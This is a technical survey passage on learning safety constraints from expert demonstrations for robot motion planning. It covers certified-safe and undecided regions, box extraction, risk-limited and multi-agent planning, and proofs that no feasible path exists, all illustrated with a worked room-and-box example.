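# Planning inside safe regions learned from demonstrations: feasibility, cost, transfer and risk

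## What demonstrations certify as safe, and what they leave undecided

In learning from demonstration, a robot or other agent learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Much of the field tries to recover what the expert wanted, as a cost or reward function. A smaller branch, constraint learning, tries to recover the rules the expert obeyed, such as keeping the cup upright, keeping the arm out of the cabinet, or staying clear of the customer. A constraint is a rule, unknown to the learner, that divides states (or states and controls, such as motor commands) into allowed and forbidden ones. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory in which an expert completes a task without violating the constraint. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) posed the problem for constraints that hold across many tasks, so that a robot can learn a rule from a few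 tasks and respect it in others.

Demonstrations contain only allowed behaviour. An expert who carries a cup without spilling it, for example, doesn't show the tilt at which it would spill. The learner can therefore classify some states as certainly allowed and perhaps some as certainly forbidden, but the rest stay undecided. What a planner can guarantee about a new path depends on how large this undecided set is and how the planner treats it.

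### Many constraints fit the same trajectories

In 2018, Chou and colleagues counted the possible forbidden sets on a grid of 25 cells, where the true forbidden set was U-shaped. Before any demonstration, each cell could be allowed or forbidden, which gives 2^25 possible sets, or more than 33.5 million. A demonstration shows only that the cells on its path are allowed. One demonstration cut the number of possible sets to 262,144, and four cut it to 256. Since 256 is 2^8, the four paths together had covered 17 cells and left eight undecided. More safe paths would never be enough to identify the forbidden set, because a learner that sees only safe paths cannot rule out that nothing is forbidden and the expert had no reason to enter the unvisited cells.

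Sometimes demonstrations don't even determine what kind of rule the motion follows. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) points out that when a method fits a mechanical joint to the observed motion of a robot's hand, a sliding joint and a hinge may both match.

Assuming that the expert acts optimally narrows the possible constraints. If an expert who wants a short path makes a detour, something probably blocked the shorter way. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) similarly describes inferred constraints as rules against highly rewarding behaviour that the expert passed up. In 2018 Chou and colleagues made the idea exact. If a trajectory links the same start and goal as an optimal demonstration, obeys all the known limits on motion and has a lower cost, it must contain at least one forbidden state. Otherwise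 the expert would have taken it. A long trajectory gives little information about which state is forbidden, so they also varied short stretches of a demonstration and held the rest fixed. If only one point differs, that point is forbidden. On the 25-cell grid, the lower-cost trajectories cut the 256 possible sets of forbidden cells to three. These differ in just two cells, at least one of them forbidden, and no further demonstration under the same cost could tell them apart. Later methods rely on weaker assumptions. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, required only that small changes could not improve a demonstration. They checked this with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that such a solution must satisfy. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without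 Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, also dropped the need for known dynamics. They learn a model of the motion from the demonstrations, generate nearby behaviour with a higher reward, and count it as evidence of what the constraint forbids. None of these methods can identify forbidden states when the expert minimised path length and moved in a straight line, because no shorter path exists.

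### The consistent set and the three regions

To reason about all the remaining constraints at once, the learner needs a parameterization: an assumed form of the constraint, for example "the forbidden set is one box", whose numbers it must then find. Write θ for those numbers and Θ for the values they may take before any data arrive. With a known function g, each θ splits the states x into an allowed set S(θ) and a forbidden set A(θ):

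S(θ) = { x : g(x, θ) ≤ 0 }

A(θ) = { x : g(x, θ) > 0 }

The consistent set F contains all parameter values under which the demonstrations would be allowed and, where the learner assumes this, optimal:

F = { θ ∈ Θ : every demonstration stays in S(θ) and, if assumed, is optimal under θ }

The certified region consists of the states that every constraint in F allows. The certified-unsafe region consists of the states that every constraint in F forbids. Whatever some constraints in F allow and others forbid makes up the undecided region, U:

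G_safe = ⋂ S(θ), taken over all θ in F

G_unsafe = ⋂ A(θ), taken over all θ in F

U = all states in neither G_safe nor G_unsafe

The two intersections come from *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019). On the 25-cell grid, after four demonstrations and with optimality assumed, they certify 17 cells as safe and six as unsafe, leaving two undecided. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) defines "possibly unsafe" states as those that at least one consistent constraint forbids, so the term covers both the certified-unsafe and the undecided regions.

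Both intersections grow when F shrinks. A new demonstration can shrink F, and so can a new assumption, even a false one. The certified region lies inside the truly allowed set as long as F contains the true θ, but a false assumption can remove the true θ from F.

### A room with one box

In a small example, a robot has to travel from the start (x, y) = (1, 8) to the goal (9, 8) in a room 10 units wide and 10 high. The learner assumes that the forbidden set is one box with sides parallel to the walls. The box spans x from 4 to 6, and its bottom is at y = 2. Its top is at an unknown height h between 3 and 11, where any value above 10 means the box reaches the ceiling. The robot may touch the boundary of the box.

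A single demonstration could show a learner three sides of a box but little about its top. Suppose that an expert who always takes the shortest path went from (1, 2.5) to (9, 2.5), turning at (4, 2) and (6, 2). A shortest path around a box turns only at its corners, so the two turns reveal the left side, the right side and the bottom. The expert went down by 0.5 to pass underneath, and would have gone over the box if its top had been less than 0.5 above the straight line from start to goal, so the height of the top, h, is at least 3. The upper limit of 11 comes from Θ, the range the learner allowed for h at the outset, and not from the demonstration. Chou and colleagues described a similar case in 2020, in which one demonstration and two safe states fix the lower edges of a box and leave its upper edges unknown in both directions.

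Here θ is the single number h, and F is the interval from 3 to 11. The room divides as follows:

| Region | States | Area (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | x ≤ 4, or x ≥ 6, or y ≤ 2 | 84 |
| Certified-unsafe | 4 < x < 6 and 2 < y < 3 | 2 |
| Undecided | 4 < x < 6 and 3 ≤ y ≤ 10 | 14 |

The start and the goal both lie in the certified region, on opposite sides of the undecided column.

### How much of the region comes from assumptions

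One demonstrated path certifies 84 per cent of the room, but nearly all of that depends on the assumption that the forbidden region is one box. Without an assumed shape, the certified-safe region would shrink to the path itself, which has no area, because a forbidden patch could sit anywhere the expert did not go. Most of the certified-unsafe region would also be lost, because two thin posts at x = 4 and x = 6 explain the dip as well as a solid box does.

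Allowing a second box also prevents the learner from certifying any state off the demonstrated path as safe. A small second box could cover any such state, and the demonstration would still be optimal, because the extra box would not shorten any other route. Certifying these states therefore requires knowing that there is only one box, not just that forbidden regions are box-shaped.

The published methods show the same dependence. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) compares a grid, where each cell has its own independent label, with an assumed shape. On a grid, nothing learned about one cell can certify another as safe. With an assumed shape this is possible, as the paper's counterexample shows. Suppose the forbidden set is a single interval, two points k1 and k2 are known to be allowed, and some point between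 them is known to be forbidden. An interval that contained the forbidden point and also reached left of k1 would have to contain k1, which is allowed. So everything left of k1 is certified safe, and by the same reasoning so is everything right of k2, although no demonstration went there. The argument needs the forbidden point as well as the shape, and the forbidden point is inferred from the optimality of the demonstrations.

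If the allowed set is known to be a box, safe demonstrations alone can certify more, because any box that contains all the demonstrated states also contains the smallest box around them, so everything in that smallest box is safe. In 2019, Chou and colleagues tested this case with a simulated seven-joint arm carrying a cup within six-dimensional limits on the position and tilt of its hand. After seven computer-generated optimal demonstrations, the certified region matched the true allowed set. In a second experiment in the same paper, the forbidden set was U-shaped, and the method added boxes whenever the current number could no longer explain the data. The third demonstration forced it from two boxes to three, and the overlap between the certified regions and the true ones fell because the extra box widened the range of possible constraints more than the new demonstration narrowed it.

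What can be certified also depends on what the learner assumes about the expert. In a two-dimensional example from 2020, Chou and colleagues used two demonstrations that bend around an obstacle. If the learner assumes they are the shortest paths overall, it can certify a block of states as unsafe. If it assumes they are only locally optimal, neither the certified-safe nor the certified-unsafe region has any area, because a horizontal line obstacle with no thickness would explain both paths. For another pair of demonstrations, they varied what the learner knew about the expert's cost. One family of costs had only two unknown weights but allowed them to be negative, so the demonstrations also fitted an expert who prefers long paths and faces no obstacle, and both certified regions were empty. A second family had twenty unknown weights, all of which penalised length, and the method recovered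 the allowed and forbidden sets completely. The number of unknown weights mattered less than whether they could explain the detour without an obstacle.

### Four ways to plan with undecided states

The planners in this literature differ mainly in what they do with a state such as (5, 7), halfway up the undecided column.

A certified-only planner accepts a path only if all of it lies in the certified region, so it rejects every path through (5, 7). Chou and colleagues proposed this use of the region in 2020, and its guarantee depends on the assumptions behind F. Later that year, the same three researchers wrote in their paper on uncertainty-aware planning that the region can be tiny or split into separate pieces, and then the planner finds no path. In a cluttered home, they argue, demonstrations would have to involve every one of the many constraints before a path could be guaranteed safe.

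At the other extreme, an optimistic planner treats undecided states as allowed until it learns otherwise. It plans through (5, 7) if that is optimal. Chou and colleagues used such a planner for comparison in 2020. It avoided only the certified-unsafe region and replanned each time it violated the constraint.

A point-estimate planner picks one constraint consistent with the demonstration and treats it as the truth. It allows (5, 7) if it picks h = 5 and forbids it if it picks h = 8. Both values fit the demonstration equally well, so the result depends on the rule for picking. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from an expert's behaviour in a reward-driven task by looking for the minimal set that makes the demonstrations most likely. A learner that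 also preferred the smallest box would choose h = 3, and its planner would then allow exactly the same states as the optimistic planner.

Much recent work produces a single estimate of the constraint. Zhang and colleagues train one neural network to represent it. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) simulates random inputs, keeps the ones that cost less than the demonstration, assumes that they violate the constraint, and solves for one parameter value that fits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) searches greedily among the states that no expert visited and scores each by how well prohibiting it explains the data. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) fits one clearance distance around an obstacle, and a wheeled robot then reached its goal with perfect obstacle safety in simulation and on hardware. One rival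 method had a 99.7 per cent rate of avoiding the obstacle but only an 18.4 per cent rate of keeping the learned clearance. The learned distance was evidently stricter than collision avoidance required, so a point estimate can also err towards caution. Point estimates can also be unstable. In the 2019 experiments of Chou and colleagues, a neural network that learned a single constraint was less accurate on the arm task, and its accuracy could rise and fall as demonstrations were added. The method that used all constraints consistent with the demonstrations performed more steadily.

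A planner with a risk limit needs a belief, that is, a probability distribution over the constraints in F. In the 2020 method of Chou and colleagues, the learner starts from a prior p(θ), assumes that every consistent constraint was equally likely to give rise to the demonstrations, discards the probability outside F and rescales the rest:

b(θ) = p(θ) / ∫_F p(θ′) dθ′ for θ in F, and 0 elsewhere

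The planner then looks for the lowest-cost path whose probability of violating the constraint under the belief b is at most ε, the risk limit. Assuming a shape for the constraint is one way to form a belief. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) instead uses a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions, and draws many plausible constraints from it to gauge how much uncertainty one set of demonstrations leaves.

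In the room example, if h is believed to be uniformly distributed between 3 and 11, the state (5, 7) is forbidden with probability (11 − 7)/(11 − 3) = 1/2, so any risk limit below 1/2 excludes it. With a risk limit of zero, the planner behaves like the certified-only planner, as long as the belief gives some weight to every part of F.

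## Extracting the certified region and giving it to a planner

In the room example, the consistent set F is a single interval, so the certified region is easy to read off. In most problems, F is the solution set of a large system of equations and inequalities, and we can't list its members. A planner needs something simpler, either a yes-or-no test of whether a given state is in the certified region or a collection of shapes to stay inside. In 2019, Chou and colleagues showed how to compute both for experts whose demonstrations are close to the best possible. In 2020, Chou and colleagues adapted the procedure to experts who are only locally optimal.

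### Querying a single state

The 2020 procedure builds on the problem of finding one constraint that explains the demonstrations. The unknowns in that problem are θ and a set of multipliers for each demonstration, which measure how strongly each constraint influences the expert's path. The KKT conditions require the path to stay in the allowed set. No multiplier can be negative, and each must be zero wherever the path doesn't touch its constraint. The gradient of the cost must also be exactly balanced by the constraint gradients, weighted by their multipliers. F contains every θ for which multipliers meeting these conditions exist.

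To query a state p, the learner adds the requirement that p be forbidden:

find θ in F such that g(p, θ) > 0

If this problem has no solution, every consistent constraint allows p, so p belongs to the certified region. With the requirement reversed to g(p, θ) ≤ 0, the same test shows whether p is certified-unsafe. If both problems have solutions, p is undecided. In the room example, (5, 7) is undecided. The state (2, 7) is certified because no h between 3 and 11 gives a box that reaches x = 2.

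This kind of certificate is valid only if the solver proves that no counterexample exists, and running out of time before finding one isn't proof. The learner must also check beforehand that F isn't empty. If no constraint of the assumed form explains the demonstrations, neither problem has a solution for any state, so every state would be certified as both safe and unsafe.

For boxes, and for other forbidden sets with flat faces whose positions are the only unknowns, the query is a mixed-integer linear program, in which all conditions are linear and some variables can only be 0 or 1. A state lies outside a box if it is beyond at least one face, and the 0-or-1 variables record which. Standard solvers can prove that such a program has no solution. However, in the 2020 method the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and each query solves the whole program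 again.

### From one state to a volume

Single queries can't cover a continuous space. Chou and colleagues therefore search for the nearest counterexample to a query state q, letting both θ and a second state p vary:

ε(q) = the smallest value of max |pᵢ − qᵢ|, over all states p and all θ in F with g(p, θ) > 0

The distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, so the states within a given distance of q form a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. No consistent constraint forbids a state at a distance less than ε(q) from q, so any box centered at q with a half-width below ε(q) lies in the certified region. Searching for the nearest state that some consistent constraint allows gives certified-unsafe boxes in the same way.

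In the room, the nearest state to (2, 7) that some consistent constraint forbids is 2 away, just beyond x = 4. A query at (2, 7) therefore certifies the square with x from 0 to 4 and y from 5 to 9, an area of 16. A query at (3.9, 7) certifies a square of area 0.04, because the undecided column is only 0.1 away. Seven queries can cover all 84 units of the certified region: three on the left side at (2, 2), (2, 6) and (2, 8), three at the matching points on the right, and one at (5, 1) for the passage under the box.

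A learner that doesn't know the shape in advance has to place its queries less neatly. In 2019, Chou and colleagues sampled query centres at random for a forbidden set shaped like a diagonal "I", which no finite number of upright boxes can reproduce exactly. Explaining four demonstrations required six boxes, and the extracted volumes covered the true allowed and forbidden sets far better than the earlier grid method did.

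When the forbidden set is a single upright box, the same 2019 paper gives a faster method. The learner starts from a certified-unsafe state, which every consistent box contains, and searches outwards in both directions along each axis until it reaches states that are certified safe. Everything outside the smallest box around those end points is also certified safe. In the room, four searches from (5, 2.5) end at x = 4, x = 6, y = 2 and the ceiling, and recover the full 84 units. In other cases, the method can miss part of the certified region. If one consistent box is wide and low and another is narrow and tall, the smallest box around both has corners that neither of them covers, and the learner does not certify those corners.

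Box extraction also works for fewer kinds of constraint than the single-state query does. Because the nearby state p is an unknown, a constraint with a curved boundary makes the program nonlinear. The 2020 method offers only single-state queries for such constraints.

### Storing boxes or querying during planning

A planner can use these tools either to extract many boxes before the search and store their union, or to query each state as the search reaches it.

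With stored boxes, checking a state takes a few coordinate comparisons. The planner accepts a path if every state on it lies in some stored box. But the boxes usually cover only part of the certified region, so the planner may reject a certified path. Querying on demand avoids this by testing whether a state is in the region itself, but it is slow. In the arm and quadrotor experiments of 2020, the average query took between 0.07 and 43 seconds, and a planner that samples many candidate paths needs many queries. Chou and colleagues suggested starting each query from the result of an earlier one, because such planners tend to test states close together.

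Stored boxes also help because both methods check a path only at separate time steps, so a robot could clip a forbidden corner between two certified states. If two successive states lie in the same stored box, the straight segment between them does too, whereas querying each state separately doesn't show that the segment is safe.

The boxes also stay valid when new demonstrations arrive, as long as the parameterization doesn't change, because new data can only enlarge the certified region. The learner may also find larger boxes. If a demonstration forces the learner to add another box to the assumed forbidden set, as happened with the U-shaped set in 2019, F comes from a larger family of constraints, so the learner has to discard the stored volumes and extract new ones.

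When the stored region is too small to contain any path, the planner can still avoid the certified-unsafe boxes. Chou and colleagues describe the resulting path as not definitely unsafe, which is the strongest guarantee an optimistic planner can provide.

### Why certified states are truly allowed

A theorem guarantees that the certified region is conservative, meaning that it may leave out allowed states but never includes a forbidden one. In the theorem's short proof, θ* denotes the true parameter.

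1. The demonstrations are allowed and locally optimal under the true constraint, so they satisfy the KKT conditions with θ = θ*. Hence θ* is in F.
2. If x is in the certified region, then g(x, θ) ≤ 0 for every θ in F.
3. In particular g(x, θ*) ≤ 0, so the true constraint allows x.

The same argument shows that the true constraint forbids every certified-unsafe state. Nothing in the proof requires F to be small or the demonstrations to be informative. It needs only θ* to be in F, so a learner may add wrong parameter values to F without losing the guarantee. Suppose F lies inside a larger set F′. A state that every member of F′ allows is also one that every member of F allows, so

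certified region from F′ ⊆ certified region from F ⊆ truly allowed set

Suppose the learner could determine only that the left side of the box in the room lies between x = 3 and x = 4. The strip between those lines would become undecided above y = 2, and the certified area would fall from 84 to 76, all of which the robot could still safely use.

Chou and colleagues used this property to handle constraints in which θ multiplies the state, as it does when the slope of a face is unknown. The balance condition then contains products of θ and the multipliers, and a linear program can't represent a product of two continuous unknowns. They replaced each product with a free variable that must be zero when the multiplier is zero. This approximation loosens the problem only where a demonstration touches the constraint. It admits some θ values that don't explain the demonstrations, so the learner can't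 trust any single θ it recovers, but it can still query states and rely on a positive answer. When the expert's cost is also uncertain, the learner treats the cost weights as further unknowns and certifies a state only if it is allowed under every combination of weights and constraint that fits the data.

The guarantee fails when θ* is not in F, which can happen if the assumed form is too simple. In 2019 Chou and colleagues proved that the regions remain conservative if the learner assumes at least as many boxes as the true forbidden set needs, but may not if it assumes fewer. In their experiment with the U-shaped set, the learner marked some allowed states as certainly forbidden when it used two boxes, but not when it used three. The demonstrations alone can't show how many boxes are enough, because part of the forbidden set may not have affected any of them. A generous limit from prior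 knowledge would preserve the guarantee, but it can leave almost nothing to certify, as with the second box in the room.

If an imperfect expert gives a demonstration that isn't quite locally optimal, there may be no θ that satisfies the KKT conditions exactly, and the learner has to look for values that violate them as little as possible. In general nobody knows how much violation a given amount of extra cost produces, so the theorem doesn't carry over. Chou and colleagues report that the regions recovered from suboptimal demonstrations in their experiments still tended to be conservative, but this isn't guaranteed.

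### Several interacting agents

When two robots must avoid each other, whether a position is safe depends on where the other robot is at that moment. Zhang, Chiu and Chou extended the procedure to such cases in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (2025, revised February 2026). They assume that each demonstration is a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can lower its own cost by slightly changing its path while the others keep to theirs. F then contains the parameter values that satisfy every agent's KKT conditions simultaneously. The conservativeness proof applies unchanged.

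Treating the agents separately can leave F empty. In a simulation with three quadcopters, the second had to stay at least 8 units from the others, but the second and third kept 9 units apart because the third had a stricter rule. The multi-agent method recovered all the distances exactly. The single-agent method of 2020, which treated the other two quadcopters as moving obstacles, found no distance that explained the second quadcopter's whole path and wrongly classified that path as suboptimal.

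Zhang and colleagues certify joint trajectories, the states and controls of all agents at all time steps. For two robots with four state variables and two controls each, a joint trajectory of ten time steps is a point in 120 dimensions. They extract volumes around such points just as the earlier method does around states. Given a joint trajectory, they find the nearest one that some consistent constraint forbids, at distance ε. Every joint trajectory that differs from the original by less than ε in each coordinate at each time step is certified. This volume resembles a tube around the plan. They suggest querying safe trajectories close to the demonstrations, where certified volumes are most likely to exist.

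The alternative is to extract volumes of parameters, which is easier when the constraint has few parameters but a complicated effect on trajectories. One example is a line-of-sight rule that requires a robot to keep another robot inside a cone in front of it, where only the cone's width is unknown. The learner picks a parameter value for which some demonstration would violate the constraint and computes the distance r to the nearest member of F. It can then reject every value closer than r. In the room, h = 2.2 is 0.8 away from the nearest consistent value, 3, so one query rejects everything between 1.4 and 3. The values that remain after these queries always include all of F, so by the argument about larger consistent sets, whatever they all allow is certified.

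For planning without stored volumes, Zhang and colleagues use model predictive path integral control, a method that improves a plan by averaging random variations of it. Each round has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the current control sequence to make a batch of variations, and simulate the trajectory that each one produces.
2. For each trajectory, ask the solver for a consistent constraint that forbids it.
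3. If there is one, measure by how much the trajectory violates it. Otherwise set the violation to zero.
4. Average the control sequences, giving each a weight of exp(−cost − violation), and use the average as the next plan.

In a simulated test of this method, two agents had to stay 5 units apart. The only demonstration showed them swapping places along a diagonal, and the new task was to swap along a horizontal line. The planner made 1,120 queries over 70 rounds of 16 variations, and the solver took 293 seconds. The final plan kept the required distance throughout.

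The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that success. A violation only lowers a variation's weight, and an average of certified trajectories can be forbidden, for instance when half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The published algorithm doesn't query the averaged plan, so anyone who needs the guarantee should add that query at the end.

Most of the other tests in the paper used extracted volumes directly. In one simulation, two agents had to keep out of a four-sided zone around each other. The method recovered the zone from two demonstrations in 55 seconds, and the plans it made for new starts and goals stayed outside it. In another, two quadcopters never touched some faces of a box-shaped zone during the demonstration, so the learner couldn't locate them. The plan it made inside the certified volume was still safe.

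In the hardware tests, pairs of wheeled robots demonstrated how to avoid each other and then carried out new crossings. The demonstrations were not exactly optimal, so the conservativeness theorem didn't apply, and the learner recovered the constraint less accurately for a box-shaped zone. The robots still satisfied the true constraint in all four new crossings, two with a circular zone and two with a box-shaped one. These results are encouraging, but four plans are too few to estimate how often the method would fail with imperfect demonstrations.

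### Comparison with a point estimate

Zhang and colleagues also compared extracted volumes with a point estimate. Two simulated agents had to avoid a box-shaped zone around each other. A single demonstration revealed the zone's left, top and right edges but not its bottom edge, which was at y = −4.5. The point estimate put that edge at y = −3, so the planner treated a forbidden strip 1.5 units deep as free, and its plan violated the constraint. The plan based on extracted volumes was safe.

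The robot in the room would make the same mistake if it took h to be 5 when it was really 9.

The comparison shows that a point estimate can fail in this way, but one constructed case can't show how often. An estimate that erred in the other direction, for example at y = −5, would also have given a safe plan. The certified-only planner avoided the error, but its plan coincided with the demonstration, so the test doesn't show that it could find a new route where the point estimate failed.

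A larger comparison in the same paper used 100 demonstrations with different starts and goals. It tested the constraint-learning method against one that treats collision avoidance as part of each agent's cost. The cost-based method produced plans that violated the constraint 36 per cent of the time, while the constraint-learning method never did. The constraint-learning method was also somewhat faster, averaging 69 milliseconds against 99. However, it planned with the recovered constraint itself and didn't need extracted volumes. The result favours hard constraints over penalties, but provides little evidence about how to plan when several constraints remain possible.

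*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026), a more recent paper from the same line of research, returns to a single estimate. It learns one set of parameters from video and adds a safety margin that reflects how far its predictions of the motion may drift. The paper also bounds the error in the learned distances and angles, assuming that a demonstration touches each limit in question and so fixes its value. The margin can absorb errors in perception and prediction, but it isn't designed to cover a limit that no demonstration touched, such as the top of the box in the room.

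## Checking whether the region connects start and goal

A certified region is useful to a planner only if it contains a path from the start to the goal. In the room, the robot can stay inside the region by going straight from (1, 8) to (4, 2), along the underside of the box to (6, 2), and then straight to (9, 8).

Suppose someone fills the passage under the box with a wall, and the robot knows about it. The wall takes up 4 of the 84 certified units. The other 80 form two halves, one on each side of the column, with no certified path between them. Even if the top of the box is really at h = 7, which leaves the straight line from start to goal at y = 8 free, the robot cannot certify that line, because the demonstration fits h = 11 equally well and a box that high reaches the ceiling.

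A planner that fails in the closed room may report exactly what it would report if it had run out of time. The remedies differ, since a longer search can't join two halves and a new demonstration can't strengthen a weak motor. Each cause has its own test:

| Cause of failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The start or the goal is not certified | Query both states |
| The region is in separate pieces | Look for a barrier of uncertified states between start and goal |
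| The stored boxes miss part of the region | Query states in the gaps between boxes |
| The search was incomplete | Compare the number of samples with the number that a given clearance requires |
| The dynamics, control limits or time limit rule out every path | Plan without them, then restore them one at a time |

Here an uncertified state is one that is undecided, certified-unsafe or inside a known obstacle.

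### Start and goal

Two queries are enough to check the first case. If the goal is undecided, no certified path can end there. An undecided start is easier to resolve because the robot is already there. If it isn't violating the constraint, the state must be allowed, and the learner can discard every θ that forbids it. For example, a robot standing safely at (5, 9) shows that h is at most 9, which certifies everything from y = 9 to the ceiling and opens a route over the box. If the start is certified unsafe but the robot is there without violating the constraint, F doesn't contain the true constraint, and the learner can't rely on the rest of the region either.

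### Proving that the region is in pieces

To prove that no path exists, one can exhibit a barrier. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (2024) defines an infeasibility proof as a closed surface M(q) = 0 that lies entirely inside the obstacles and has the start and the goal on opposite sides:

M(start) · M(goal) < 0

For the closed room, we treat every uncertified state as an obstacle and use M(x, y) = x − 5. The product of M at the start and goal is (−4)(4) = −16, so they lie on opposite sides of the line x = 5. Every point of that line between floor and ceiling lies either in the known wall or in the part of the column that some consistent constraint forbids, so the line is a barrier. When the passage is open, the line is no longer a barrier because it contains certified states such as (5, 1).

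*Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) gives a short proof that no free path exists if a barrier separates the start from the goal. A free path avoids all obstacles, so it also avoids the barrier. It would then connect the start and the goal without crossing the barrier that separates them, which is a contradiction.

If a query fails to certify a state, the solver returns a consistent θ that forbids it. Every other state that this θ forbids is uncertified too, so the learner doesn't have to query every point of a barrier, which would be slow when a single query can take many seconds. For example, a query at (5, 10) can only return a value of h above 10, and that one box and the known wall together divide the room.

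Whether the barrier could be removed depends on what it is made of. If it consists only of known obstacles and certified-unsafe states, the true constraint forbids crossing it and no allowed path exists, provided that F contains the true θ. In the closed room, most of the barrier is undecided, so an allowed path may well exist.

A barrier can also combine parts of different constraints. For example, two doorways might connect the halves of a room, and the demonstrations might show that an obstacle blocks one of them but not which. Every constraint consistent with the demonstrations leaves one doorway open, so the goal is certainly reachable. But neither doorway is certified, so the certified-only planner fails. The lack of a certified path therefore doesn't even show that the goal might be unreachable.

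When no path exists, Rath and colleagues' method also identifies the obstacles that block the way. The straight line from start to goal must then cross a barrier, so the method finds the points where this line enters or leaves an obstacle, traces the obstacle surfaces outwards from there, and records which obstacle is nearest at each point. In simulated tests, the method took 3 to 7 seconds for robots with four joints and 82 to 261 seconds for robots with five. With six joints, the graphics card ran out of memory.

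The proof can be wrong if the mesh used for tracing is too coarse, because the mesh can close a gap that is really open. In one of Rath and colleagues' examples, a mesh three times as coarse produced a barrier that did not exist. They derive a maximum mesh size from the geometry of the robot and its surroundings, but leave the proof that it suffices to future work. For one of the five-joint robots, the maximum was 0.101, and they used 0.1. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) instead divides the space into discrete cells, and classifies the problem as infeasible when obstacles split the free cells into regions with the start in one and the goal in another. When the forbidden sets are boxes in the planning space, the learner doesn't need to choose a resolution, because it can use the positions of their faces to check exactly whether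 the boxes meet.

### Gaps between stored boxes

A planner that works with stored boxes may fail even when the certified region is connected. *Fast Path Planning Through Large Collections of Safe Boxes* (2023) describes a graph in which each vertex is a pair of intersecting boxes and each edge joins two pairs that share a box. The planner converts a path through this graph into a path for the robot by choosing a point in each intersection and connecting the points in order with line segments. Each segment lies inside a single box, so the whole path is safe.

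If the graph contains no route from a box around the start to a box around the goal, no path exists inside the stored boxes, but the certified region may still contain one. For example, some of the seven squares that covered the room in the previous section meet only along an edge. If the learner shrinks each square by 0.01 on every side to allow for rounding errors in the solver, the squares still cover more than 83 of the 84 units, but they form five separate pieces: two on the left, two on the right and one under the box.

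Four more queries close the gaps. A query at (4, 1) certifies the square with x from 3 to 5 and y from 0 to 2, which overlaps both the lower left square and the one in the passage. Queries at (6, 1), (2, 4) and (8, 4) close the other gaps. The total area hardly changes, so coverage, a common measure in the experiments in the previous section, does not reliably show whether a planner can use the boxes. Placing queries where two pieces come close to each other is better than placing them at random.

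### Incomplete searches

Many planners for robots with several joints sample states at random and connect neighbouring ones. *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011) defines a problem as robustly feasible if some solution keeps a positive distance δ from every obstacle. For these problems, the probability that the standard planners find a path approaches one as the number of samples grows. So a search that stops without finding a path suggests that none exists but doesn't prove it.

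According to *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via $\epsilon$-nets* (2019), a finite set of well-spread samples guarantees that the planner finds a path if one with clearance δ exists. If the planner fails with such a set, any path that exists must have a clearance below δ. The number of samples that suffices grows roughly as (1/δ)^d in d dimensions. In the room, the open passage is 2 units high and allows a clearance of 1. If the wall left a slit 0.2 high, the clearance would be at most 0.1, and the number of samples would rise more than a hundredfold. For a seven-joint arm, halving the clearance multiplies the number by at least 128.

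A certified region can also have no clearance anywhere. If no shape is assumed for it, the region consists only of the demonstrated paths, and a random sample has zero probability of landing on one. A planner could then fail even at the task the expert demonstrated. Adding the demonstrated states to the planner's graph by hand avoids this.

### Dynamics, control limits and time

The discussion so far assumes that the robot can move in any direction and stop at will. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* considers only such geometric problems, as do Rath and colleagues. A barrier in the space of positions also blocks a robot with limited motors, because the limits only remove paths. However, such a robot may be unable to follow a certified route.

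*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, which contains the states that satisfy the constraint now, from a policy's feasible set, which contains the states from which the policy will keep satisfying it. Suppose the robot is at (3.5, 7), moving right at 2 units per second, and can brake by at most 1 unit per second squared. It needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 units to stop, but the undecided column is only half a unit away, so it can't brake in time to stay in the certified region, even though its current position is certified.

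A time limit can rule out every certified path, as a wall can. With the passage open, every certified path goes down at least 6 units and back up at least 6 while moving 8 units sideways. A robot with a top speed of 1 unit per second can't do that in 12 seconds, although the straight line would take only 8. In a 2020 test by Chou and colleagues, a limit of 30 time steps left a quadrotor with no plan that satisfied every consistent constraint.

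The first step in finding out which limit is responsible is to plan without any of them. If this fails for one of the earlier reasons, the limits aren't the main problem. If it succeeds, the next step is to restore the limits one at a time until no path remains. The order can affect which limit seems responsible, because two limits may each leave a path open but together rule out every path.

Checking for barriers is worthwhile even when the planner reports success, because a planner that checks only the state at each time step can miss a crossing between them. For example, a robot that covers 2 units per time step can go from (4, 8) to (6, 8) in one step. Both states are certified, but the move crosses the undecided column. In their 2018 experiments, Chou and colleagues noted that straight lines between successive states of some demonstrations cut through the forbidden set, because only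 the states themselves had to stay outside it.

### How small the region can be

Chou and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that every truly allowed state lies on some safe optimal demonstration, so demonstrations can in principle certify all such states. If an expert demonstrates the exact task at which the planner failed, the demonstrated path is itself certified, but this leaves the planner little to do.

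This concerns the demonstrations an expert could give. But the learner may be able to certify almost nothing as safe beyond the paths in the demonstrations it actually has, and two of the 2020 examples in the first section show how this can happen.

In one case, the learner assumed only that the demonstrations were locally optimal, and neither certified region had any area. A planner restricted to certified safe states could then only retrace the demonstrations.

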